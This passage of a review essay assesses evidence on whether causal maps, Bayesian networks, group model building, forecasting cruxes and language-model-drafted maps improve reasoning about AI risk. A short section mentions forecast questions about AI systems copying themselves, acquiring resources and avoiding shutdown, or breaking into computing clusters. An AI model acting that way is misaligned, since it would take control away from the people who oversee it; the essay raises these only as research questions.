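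Kleinberg and Marsh also got more correct answers while keeping the full diagram. When they coloured the relevant part orange, 81% of answers on the 12 topics were correct, compared with 65% without the colour.

Most maps of AI risk have far more than 12 boxes, so a reader with one decision to make would probably do better with an extract, but someone has to choose what it includes. Kleinberg and Marsh kept the boxes that led to the answer they wanted, so their scores partly measure how well a diagram steers people towards its author's answer.

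A diagram strongly steered the answers to one of their questions, in which Daniel wants to lose weight and can either add vegetables to his weekend recipes or fast-forward through television commercials. Without a diagram, 96% of people chose adding vegetables and 1% chose skipping the commercials. With a three-box chain from food advertising to diet to weight, 55% chose adding vegetables and 44% chose skipping the commercials. The researchers didn't count either answer as wrong. But if each arrow in the chain works 80% of the time, changing the diet directly works 80% of the time, while skipping the commercials works only 64% because it depends on both arrows.

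The first box in a map of AI risk could influence readers in the same way. They may favour slowing the race if the chain starts with competition between developers, or longer tests if it starts with brief testing. The mapmaker might have chosen the starting point only to save space.

Letting readers decide how much they see doesn't fully solve the problem. Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose whether to see a diagram and how much detail it showed. Those who chose no diagram were the most confident on average but got the fewest answers right, 65% compared with 80% for those who chose the simple diagram. Different kinds of people may have made each choice, so the diagram may not explain the whole gap.

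### Building a probability network

Drawing a network and calculating with it may help more than looking at someone else's diagram. *BARD* (Nicholson and Korb, 2020) describes software that guides beginners through building a Bayesian belief network. Team members first work anonymously, then compare their answers, with a facilitator to keep them on track. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid for the project, hoping to improve the reasoning in intelligence reports.

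The test problems contained traps. One trap is called "explaining away". Suppose there is a 30% chance that it rained last night and, independently, a 20% chance that the sprinkler was on, and that nothing else can wet the lawn. If the lawn is wet, the probability that the sprinkler was on rises to

0.20 / (1 − 0.70 × 0.80) = 45%

If you then learn that it rained, the probability should go back to 20%, because the rain fully accounts for the wet lawn. Many people find this adjustment difficult, but a Bayesian network makes it automatically.

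In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), Korb, Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned 198 people to teams that used BARD and 58 to work alone with ordinary office software and some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks, the teams earned 41% of the available marks and the individuals 17%. The teams' advantage on the three problems ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research.

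That comparison measures the combined effect of BARD's teamwork and its networks. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, compared people working alone. The 29 people who built networks earned 48% of the marks, and the 30 who had only general training in reasoning earned 32%, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. The network group also had two more hours of training, which could explain part of the gain. The study is still good evidence that beginners can use such networks and benefit from them.

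The benefit may not carry over to AI risk, because the trial of BARD used problems ideally suited to Bayesian networks and gave participants the probabilities they needed. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly even if they are the wrong numbers. Two people who enter different probabilities for AI risk will still disagree.

### Building a map together

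In group model building, a facilitator helps people who know different parts of a problem draw a system dynamics model of it together. Participants often like the results. *Mechanisms for understanding mental model change* reports strong evidence that participants gained new insight and agreed more closely after workshops, and that both changes lasted at least a year. But these workshops had no control group, so a year of ordinary meetings might have produced the same changes.

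*Group model building wins* compares two real teams that worked on urban growth in Las Vegas over the same two years. One built a model and the other had a conventional facilitator. The researchers used transcripts and documents as well as interviews, and concluded that model building was a better foundation for sound decisions. But each method had only one team, so the difference could have come from the people involved.

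Controlled experiments have been less encouraging. In *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues had 13 groups of five draw a causal loop diagram to help with a business decision, while another 13 groups worked without support. They asked participants about the process and used simulations to judge the decisions. They concluded that "there are no winners", although the facilitator's experience seemed to matter.

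The same team then tested the diagram alone. Business students each played a magazine manager and either drew a causal loop diagram, received a finished one or had only written notes. *Potential benefits of model use in group model building* (McCardle-Keurentjes et al., 2018) found that the diagram had no effect on students' understanding of the problem's structure, the importance they gave to critical information or their confidence. The experiment had 93 students in four groups, according to the conference abstract *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

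The one difference was that, among students who drew their own diagrams, those who understood the problem better also tended to be more confident. If that result holds up, drawing a map could help a group judge whose confidence to trust, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding.

Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies of the method and wanted researchers to add more objective measures to their surveys. Such measures are still needed. O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, reviewed 32 studies of people who built or used such models. Eight measured how well people made decisions, all in laboratories. Five measured agreement or shared understanding, but none of those measured the quality of decisions.

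Agreement is a poor measure of whether a decision improved, because people may agree out of politeness or fatigue. Self-reports can also miss benefits, since participants often don't notice that their view of a problem has changed. O'Neill and colleagues cite a more hopeful result that people can decide well if they understand a system's key feedbacks, even without understanding the whole system. This fits the finding that a small, relevant diagram is more useful than a complete one.

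A team that feels it understands AI risk better after a mapping workshop has little evidence that its decisions will improve. Drawing a map may still be worthwhile in itself, as Barbrook-Johnson and Penn believe.

### Looking for the cruxes of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most direct attempt to settle a disagreement about AI risk by finding its cruxes. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists rated the danger from AI much higher than superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

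The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports on 22 participants. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other, although the typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant about 31.

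The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

A question can matter a great deal to both sides and still do little to bring them together. Suppose a concerned person thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will pass such a test, and a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance. Their estimates of catastrophe might be:

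| | Now | If AI passes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 19 | 20.5 | 15.5 |

If AI passes, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, but the gap still grows because the concerned person's estimate rises too. To find the cruxes of a disagreement, a mapmaker has to ask both people how each answer would change their estimates, not just what they consider important.

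A crux can also be worded ambiguously. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report wasn't sure whether a crux required only that surviving copies of an AI restart any copy that someone turns off, or that the AI break into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder. Two forecasters who read the crux differently could give different probabilities even if they agreed about AI.

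The 5% figure applies to one question that will be answered by 2030, so it doesn't show that 95% of the disagreement has no identifiable cause. Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These estimates are close partly because the outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' long-term worry as a surprising result. A map without dates wouldn't show disagreement about timing.

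The institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) tested a way to find more informative questions. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of future events, in which forecasters estimate the final outcome separately for each branch. Interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The average question due to be answered by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

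That is a large improvement, and it suggests that diagrams can help researchers decide what to find out. But the comparison relies on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and nine times a very small change may still be small.

Later work hasn't closed the gap. A journal article on the collaboration, Rosenberg (2025), is titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*. A September 2025 check on the 2022 tournament's forecasts, described in the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to test results that AI later achieved. This is a reason to trust their short-term AI forecasts less, but it doesn't show what the risk by 2100 is.

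No published follow-up seems to exist on whether the 22 participants changed their minds as they said they would. They might have changed them more than they predicted, if Yudkowsky is right that people respond less to an imagined surprise than to a real one.

### The case against mapping

The writer Scott Alexander gives grants to unusual projects but always turns down plans to map arguments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, he argues that real disputes rarely result from a false premise or a logical mistake. For instance, even if lockdowns hurt the economy, whether they are bad depends on how large the harms and benefits are and how someone values each.

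His other example is a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, while others distrust theoretical arguments and expect very fast change to be rare. Neither side has a fact wrong, so checking a map for false boxes won't reveal why they disagree.

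The adversarial collaboration mostly supports Alexander. Its participants had plenty of time and help, but sharing their best arguments hardly changed their estimates. Still, his own example shows that people can at least identify this kind of disagreement. The panel stated it in a sentence, and a mapmaker could turn that sentence into a box, such as "theoretical arguments like this one are usually right". Someone could then check how often similar arguments about technology have been right. That might not settle the dispute, but it would be more useful than arguing about the other boxes.

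Alexander also thinks that maps make things more complicated for nearly everyone, except perhaps people with poor working memory. The experiments don't support this for problems with a known answer. BARD helped ordinary volunteers, and argument maps helped people catch an AI system's mistakes in hard verbal puzzles in the work by Wang and colleagues described earlier. His complaint is more justified for large maps, since even full diagrams with only 12 boxes helped no more than having no diagram.

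His prediction that hardly anyone will want to use such tools is better supported. The US intelligence agencies planned an independent test of BARD and three rival systems, but so many unpaid volunteers left that the organisers stopped it early without any useful data. Korb and colleagues paid the participants in their own trial, and about half still dropped out.

Another objection is that there are "limits to legibility", meaning that people can't put all their reasons into words. An experienced engineer may distrust a design before she can say what is wrong with it. If much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from judgements like this, better maps will clarify only the part that people can already explain. As a small example, Cottier forgot his reason for one of his own arrows. The objection is plausible but hard to test, because the collaboration would have had the same result if its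 participants had been stubborn.

Leverage Research, an organisation that tried out argument mapping in the early 2010s, published a negative report on it in 2020. In *Response to Leverage's research report on "argument mapping"*, Harrison Durland, who wants to use such maps for AI policy, replies that Leverage was looking for groups to become 10 to 100 times better at reaching consensus, and that even a 10% improvement would be enormously valuable for important questions about AI. Durland is right that Leverage's standard was strangely high. BARD's teams earned about two and a half times as many marks as people working alone. Marks aren't the same as consensus, but a tool that good would still fall short of Leverage's standard.

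Durland also thinks that Leverage chose poor methods, especially formal logic, and poor topics, such as "whether the world needs saving". He and Alexander partly agree about methods, since both object to maps that treat a messy argument as a strict proof. Durland also notes that Leverage left out Kialo, a debate website he considers one of the most successful examples of mapping. He doesn't regard his replies as definitive, and says he had only half-skimmed the report on some earlier readings.

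Durland's best point is that maps could help people who haven't taken a side. Leverage focused on whether the people arguing reached agreement, but they may have staked their reputations on their views. A policymaker could still use a map to check whether anyone ever answered a particular objection. Durland adds that researchers may argue more honestly if an audience can easily see what they have ignored.

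The adversarial collaboration has the same limitation, because it measured only whether the participants changed their own minds. A neutral reader might have learned a lot from the cruxes they found. The experiments by Kleinberg and Marsh did use neutral readers, and their results suggest that such a reader would need help finding the relevant part of a map. Looking up a reply to a named objection is easier than choosing a policy, since the reader already knows what to look for. Maps may well be good for looking up replies, but none of these experiments tested that.

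## Putting numbers on a map, by hand and with language models

A policymaker deciding how strictly to limit computing power needs a map that shows more than plus and minus signs. Adding numbers for strengths, delays and probabilities lets a computer work out what follows from them. The danger is that readers can't tell from a number alone whether someone measured it or made it up.

### Coyle against Homer and Oliva

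System dynamics researchers have argued about this danger for decades. In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (1999), Coyle, who had more than 30 years' experience of building computer models, argues that modellers should sometimes stop at the diagram. He worried about "soft" factors, such as customer satisfaction, that nobody can measure directly.

A typical model multiplies a company's normal rate of orders by one number for satisfaction, another for quality and another for price. If each is 0.5, orders fall to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of normal. But customers may react only to whatever they dislike most. Orders would then fall to 50% of normal, four times as many. Coyle had seen models with as many as ten multipliers. At 0.5 each, these would cut orders to about 0.1% of normal, which is about 500 times too low if only the worst factor matters. The causal map is the same for both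 equations, so it can't show which is right.

Coyle's main example is a 1977 simulation of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilisation. In the theory behind it, the ruling elite responded to threats to its prestige by building monuments. This took commoners away from farming, food ran short, and the elite built still more monuments. Coyle thinks the diagram was useful because its loops show how the theory could explain a collapse. But the simulation also needed numbers, such as a 75-year period over which the elite averaged its monument building, for which he finds "not a shred of evidence". In the simulation, about three million Maya die within ten years and the population is effectively zero by about 820 AD, although the Maya have millions of descendants in Guatemala.

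Coyle concluded that the modellers should have kept to the diagram. The failure could also support simulation, since it revealed a problem that the diagram didn't. Either the numbers were badly wrong or the theory had left something out, such as commoners moving away.

Coyle asked in a 2000 article whether some situations are too uncertain for numbers to add anything. Homer and Oliva replied in *Maps and models in system dynamics* (2001) that simulation nearly always adds value and that people can rarely infer behaviour reliably from a map alone. In the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, Homer later called simulation the "necessary test bed" for claims about how a system changes over time. The department-store experiments support Homer and Oliva's claim about inferring behaviour, since most graduate students couldn't work out how even one stock would behave.

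Coyle agreed with Homer and Oliva that nobody can reliably infer behaviour from a complex diagram. In *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, Coyle (2001) wrote that they differed mainly over how much numbers add, and he had already called for research to measure that. One consultancy had told him that its numerical models gave more insight than its diagrams, but to the consultants rather than their clients. The field hasn't settled the matter, and Clancy and Zaini still describe significant tensions over the place of diagrams.

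Luna-Reyes and Andersen, in *Collecting and Analyzing Qualitative Data*, summarise Coyle's worry that such simulations could mislead or at least be very fragile. Modellers can test for fragility with sensitivity analysis, which means changing each uncertain number and running the model again. The uncertainty does little harm if the conclusion holds for every plausible value. Otherwise, modellers at least learn which number they need to find out.

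### Asking experts for the numbers

The MTAIR project planned to get the numbers for its map from experts. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, the team used its software to combine Carlsmith's chain of premises with "outside view" estimates, such as how often a new technology transforms the world.

No one seems to have published a set of expert probabilities for the whole map, perhaps partly because of the work involved. Meyer's chapter estimates that each argument takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time, including the interviews, so ten arguments could take one person a year or two.

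Even with good estimates, someone has to decide how to combine them. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a later numerical model. The people discussing it wanted to give the outside view more weight than the default setting did, partly because markets didn't seem to expect transformative AI soon. Suppose that a chain of premises gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and the outside view gives 2%. With 80% of the weight on the chain, the combined estimate is 16.4%. With 20% of the weight on the chain, it is 5.6%. The choice of weight can nearly triple the estimate, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that choice.

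Experts may also find it easier to answer small questions than to combine the answers. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes workshops where experts said narrower questions were easier to reason about, and where it was easier to reach consensus on them. But the organisers weren't sure whether they lost this benefit when they fed the answers through the rest of the model. That probably depends on whether the errors in the answers tend to go in the same direction. If six probabilities are each a tenth too high, their product is 77% too high. If each is independently as likely to be a tenth too low as a tenth too high, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by about a quarter.

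### A simulation of pausing AI

The 2026 project on pausing AI relied mostly on its makers' own beliefs, which they checked against existing research. They began by writing plain-English stories about how AI development affects society and politics. One group then looked for evidence for and against the stories, while another turned them into maps and eventually into a simulation with three layers:

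- Reality contains the technical and commercial forces that drive AI development.
- Perception contains the harms that AI is causing and those that people expect.
- Response contains the lobbying, activism and public concern that shape regulation.

Each layer feeds into the next, and regulation in the third limits growth in the first. This large loop contains several smaller ones. Investment strengthens the loop described earlier, where AI helps to build better AI. In another, economic dependence on AI leads to funding for lobbying against a pause, and the lobbying lets the dependence grow.

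Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full AGI, at which point many of the model's assumptions break down. Coyle had criticised a similar scale that measured a company's ability to carry out its emergency plans. He asked whether 0.5 would mean that the company could carry out half the plans or half of each plan.

The same ambiguity could change the results for AI. Suppose full AGI means completing tasks that would take a person 1,000 hours, and the best current system completes 10-hour tasks. One modeller measures capability in hours and gives the system 0.01. Another starts at tasks of 0.1 hours and counts each tenfold increase as an equal step. Ten hours is two of the four steps to 1,000 hours, so this modeller gives the system 0.5. If regulators in the model respond in proportion to capability, their response is 50 times as strong on the second scale,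 even though the modellers agree on every fact about the system.

The scales also reduce sudden events to averages. The makers point out that public anger often follows a major incident that makes headlines, but their model includes only an average rate of incidents. One disaster every ten years can have the same average as a steady series of small problems, though governments might respond to the two very differently.

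The project's members expected to be accused of false precision, and they concede that combining so many uncertain claims makes the result somewhat arbitrary. They reply that making an assumption exact enough to calculate with shows how uncertain it is, and that they noticed more unknowns as the model grew. This is a convincing reason to build a model. It is less help to people who only use one, because they see a smooth line on a graph and don't know which numbers made the model's builders uncomfortable.

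When the simulation produced a result its makers found implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a good way to find mistakes, and it would have caught the extinction of the Maya. But it also means the model's results aren't independent evidence for what its makers already expected. They seem to accept this, since they treat the output mainly as a consistency check and the model primarily as an educational resource.

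They also say that they haven't done a sensitivity analysis because they lacked time and suitable tools. They add that results which depended on exact settings would be a sign of a modelling error. The omission is serious, because in their miniature model of a capacity and its limiter, growth levels off or continues forever depending on whether one ratio is above or below 1. Users can adjust some of the full model's numbers with on-screen controls, but others are in individual boxes or in code that few people will open.

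A thorough analysis would vary the equations as well as the numbers. One of the project's main findings is that the path from AI progress to regulation has many steps, each of which weakens the pressure for regulation. If there are five steps and each passes on 70% of the pressure, multiplying them leaves 17% of the original amount, but 70% remains if the weakest step sets the limit, as in Coyle's example.

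### Maps drafted by a language model

A language model can draft a map and fill in its numbers within minutes. Meyer's system AMTAIR, described in the chapter *AMTAIR*, does this for written arguments about AI risk. In the first stage, a language model lists the factors in the text, with each cause indented beneath its effect, and a program turns the list into questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI systems seek power, and how likely it is if they don't. In the second stage, a language model answers the questions, and the software builds a Bayesian network from the answers.

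The first-stage instructions require the language model to capture any feedback loops in the text but also to produce a map without loops. The model therefore has to cut or redraw any loop, and someone who sees only the finished map won't know that it did.

The second stage turns words into numbers. Meyer's chapters suggest 85% for "very likely", but warn that "significant" might mean 10% in one text and 60% in another. Even in the demonstration, "we usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains becomes a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on, though most people would probably take "usually don't" to mean something more like 10% or 20%. The number may have come from a well-known version of this example, which uses 1%.

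The language model's printed instructions for this stage are to "estimate" the probabilities, and they include slots for the questions and the list of factors but not for the original text. Unless the model gets the text some other way, its numbers will be its own estimates about AI risk, on a map that appears to show the author's views.

Meyer's thesis is inconsistent about how well AMTAIR has performed. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix, gives an F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.80 for the structure of clearly written arguments. (F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds.) The appendix also reports that 70% of the probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates. But the main chapter says that comprehensive validation "remains future work" and describes what tests "would likely reveal". The appendix doesn't say how many texts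 its figures are based on, so they are best treated as rough.

Taken at face value, an F1 score of 0.8 could mean that the expert's map has 20 arrows and the system also draws 20, of which 16 match. The system then misses four of the expert's arrows and draws four wrong ones. If each arrow in a chain of five independently has an 80% chance of being right, the whole chain has about a 33% chance of being right.

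Errors of 0.15 can also change the final estimate substantially. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by 0.15 would reduce his total from 5.1% to 0.8%. Raising them all by 0.15, capping them at 100%, would increase it to 18%. In both cases, each estimate would still count as accurate by the appendix's measure.

People find this task hard too. Two people with experience in argument analysis independently mapped the same paper on AI risk. According to the appendix, they agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6. Some of their estimates differed by as much as 30 percentage points, according to the main chapter. Much of the uncertainty apparently comes from the text itself, so no system could remove it.

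Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The best use of that speed may be to draft the same map many times. In Meyer's first attempt, about half the boxes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and different runs gave different structures. If an arrow appears in only three of ten drafts, a person should check it against the text, though ten drafts by the same language model could all contain the same mistake. According to *Discussion*, another chapter, people review the structure before the system adds probabilities, which seems wise.

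### Checking Carlsmith's numbers

Meyer uses Carlsmith's argument as a main example, and *Context and Theoretical Foundations* gives six probabilities for it in the text and a different six in the footnotes. Neither set matches Carlsmith's own.

| Premise | Chapter's text | Chapter's footnotes | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
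| 5 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The chapter gives the total as about 5% both times, which is a fair rounding of the footnotes' 4.5% but not of the text's 6.4%. The premises also differ from Carlsmith's. The text's first premise is that transformative AI will arrive this century, while Carlsmith's is that a particular kind of system will become possible and affordable by 2070. The footnotes use his 2070 deadline but replace his premise about incentives with a 70% chance that developers will deploy misaligned systems.

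A language model may not have caused the discrepancy, because the chapter credits the list in the text to the MTAIR project and doesn't present it as AMTAIR's output. Meyer also notes that Carlsmith's paper exists in several versions with slightly different estimates. Multiplying the six numbers would have revealed the discrepancy, but nobody noticed it, perhaps because the total of 5% looked plausible.

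The 70% figure reappears in an example of policy evaluation. The *AMTAIR* chapter attributes it to Carlsmith's original model, then supposes that mandatory safety certification would cut it to between 10% and 20%. In the example, the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%, and the chapter offers a 75% reduction, plus or minus 15%, as the kind of result such models can provide. The margin of error suggests a precision that the inputs don't support, because none of Carlsmith's six premises has a probability of 70% and the effect of certification is a guess based on unnamed rules in other fields.

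### How well language models draw loops

Researchers have tested language models more carefully on causal loop diagrams. Metcalf and Schoenberg cite a 2024 bot by Hosseinichimeh and colleagues that turns text into these diagrams. In 2025, *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* used an open-source tool called sd-ai to test 11 language models on the made-up texts described earlier. Their performance varied considerably.

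A group based at the University at Buffalo now runs sd-ai and has added harder tests. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, report results for seven models from Google and Anthropic:

| Task | Tests | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a simple made-up text into a diagram | 24 | 83–100% |
| Add links to an existing diagram | 8 | 63–100% |
| Follow instructions, such as how many loops to draw | 18 | 67–89% |
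| Include the links that experts consider essential | 3 | 0–33% |

These figures are shares of whole tests passed, so they don't show how often a model gets a single arrow or sign wrong. If each text had eight links and any error meant failure, a model that passed 90% of the tests would get nearly 99% of the links right. But the made-up texts are deliberately simple and have none of the correlations, common in arguments about AI risk, that a reader could mistake for causes.

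The last task is closer to mapping a real argument. The model reads a short background text about a real situation, such as a pandemic, and has to draw a diagram that includes every factor and link in a group that experts chose, with the right signs. No model passed more than one of the three tests. They might have done better with partial credit, and three tests are too few to rank them. But the scoring ignores extra links, so a model could pass with a diagram that contains many false ones. All seven models are now out of date, and newer ones may do much better.

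Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to describe the system in detail, including any feedback loops they suspect, so that the language model only has to organise what they have written. This should produce a better diagram, but not a second opinion, because the important ideas came from the user.

Language models may be more useful as critics. When Metcalf and Schoenberg asked language models to repair simulation models with known errors, the language models passed at most three of seven tests. When asked only to find and explain the errors, they passed between five and seven. Metcalf and Schoenberg think discussion suits language models because they are already given the structure. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), which ranks models on similar tasks, says that diagnosing errors takes real understanding of the subject. Either way, someone who draws a map of AI risk by hand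 could reasonably ask a language model to check it for mistakes.

### Fifty-six weighted arrows

Longterm Wiki's *Feedback Loop & Cascade Model* shows the inconsistencies that can arise when a map has numbers but nobody calculates results from them. Its main diagram of AI risk has 24 boxes and 56 arrows, and each arrow has a weight, such as 0.35 from investment to the growth of AI capabilities. According to the page, loops that accelerate AI are stronger than loops that restrain it, but the ratio is given as 2.2 to 1 in a table, "3-4x" in the text and "2-3x" in a summary.

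None of the 56 weights has a source. The page does cite sources for some other numbers, such as Stanford's AI Index for the $152 billion a year invested in AI. But it attributes the strengths of the loops to "Model estimation", and according to its section on limitations, nobody measured them. The table of parameters lists the confidence in them as 35% to 40%, but the diagram omits this warning.

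Of the 22 boxes with arrows leading into them, 20 have incoming weights that add up to exactly 1. For example, the accident rate gets 0.5 from the gap between capability and safety, 0.3 from pressure to deploy and 0.2 from how autonomous the systems are. Whoever or whatever chose these weights apparently gave each cause a share of the total influence on its box. Comparing the shares shows which cause matters most, but not how much the accident rate would change if the gap doubled, so nobody can use these weights to calculate whether a loop will run away.

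The page lists no author. One field in its underlying data is called "llmSummary", which suggests that a language model wrote the summary but doesn't show who wrote the rest or chose the weights. The text and the diagram also don't always match. Annual spending on AI safety is about $1 billion in the diagram and $110 million to $130 million in the text.

A more basic mistake is that none of the weights is negative. The arrow from safety progress to the gap between capability and safety has a weight of 0.4, although progress on safety should narrow the gap. That arrow is part of a loop that runs from accidents to public concern, regulation, safety investment, safety progress, the gap and back to accidents. The loop would be balancing if the arrow's weight were negative. Taken literally, the current weights imply that regulation makes accidents more common. The error would have been easy to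 notice in a simulation of the diagram, because accidents would have risen whenever safety research improved.
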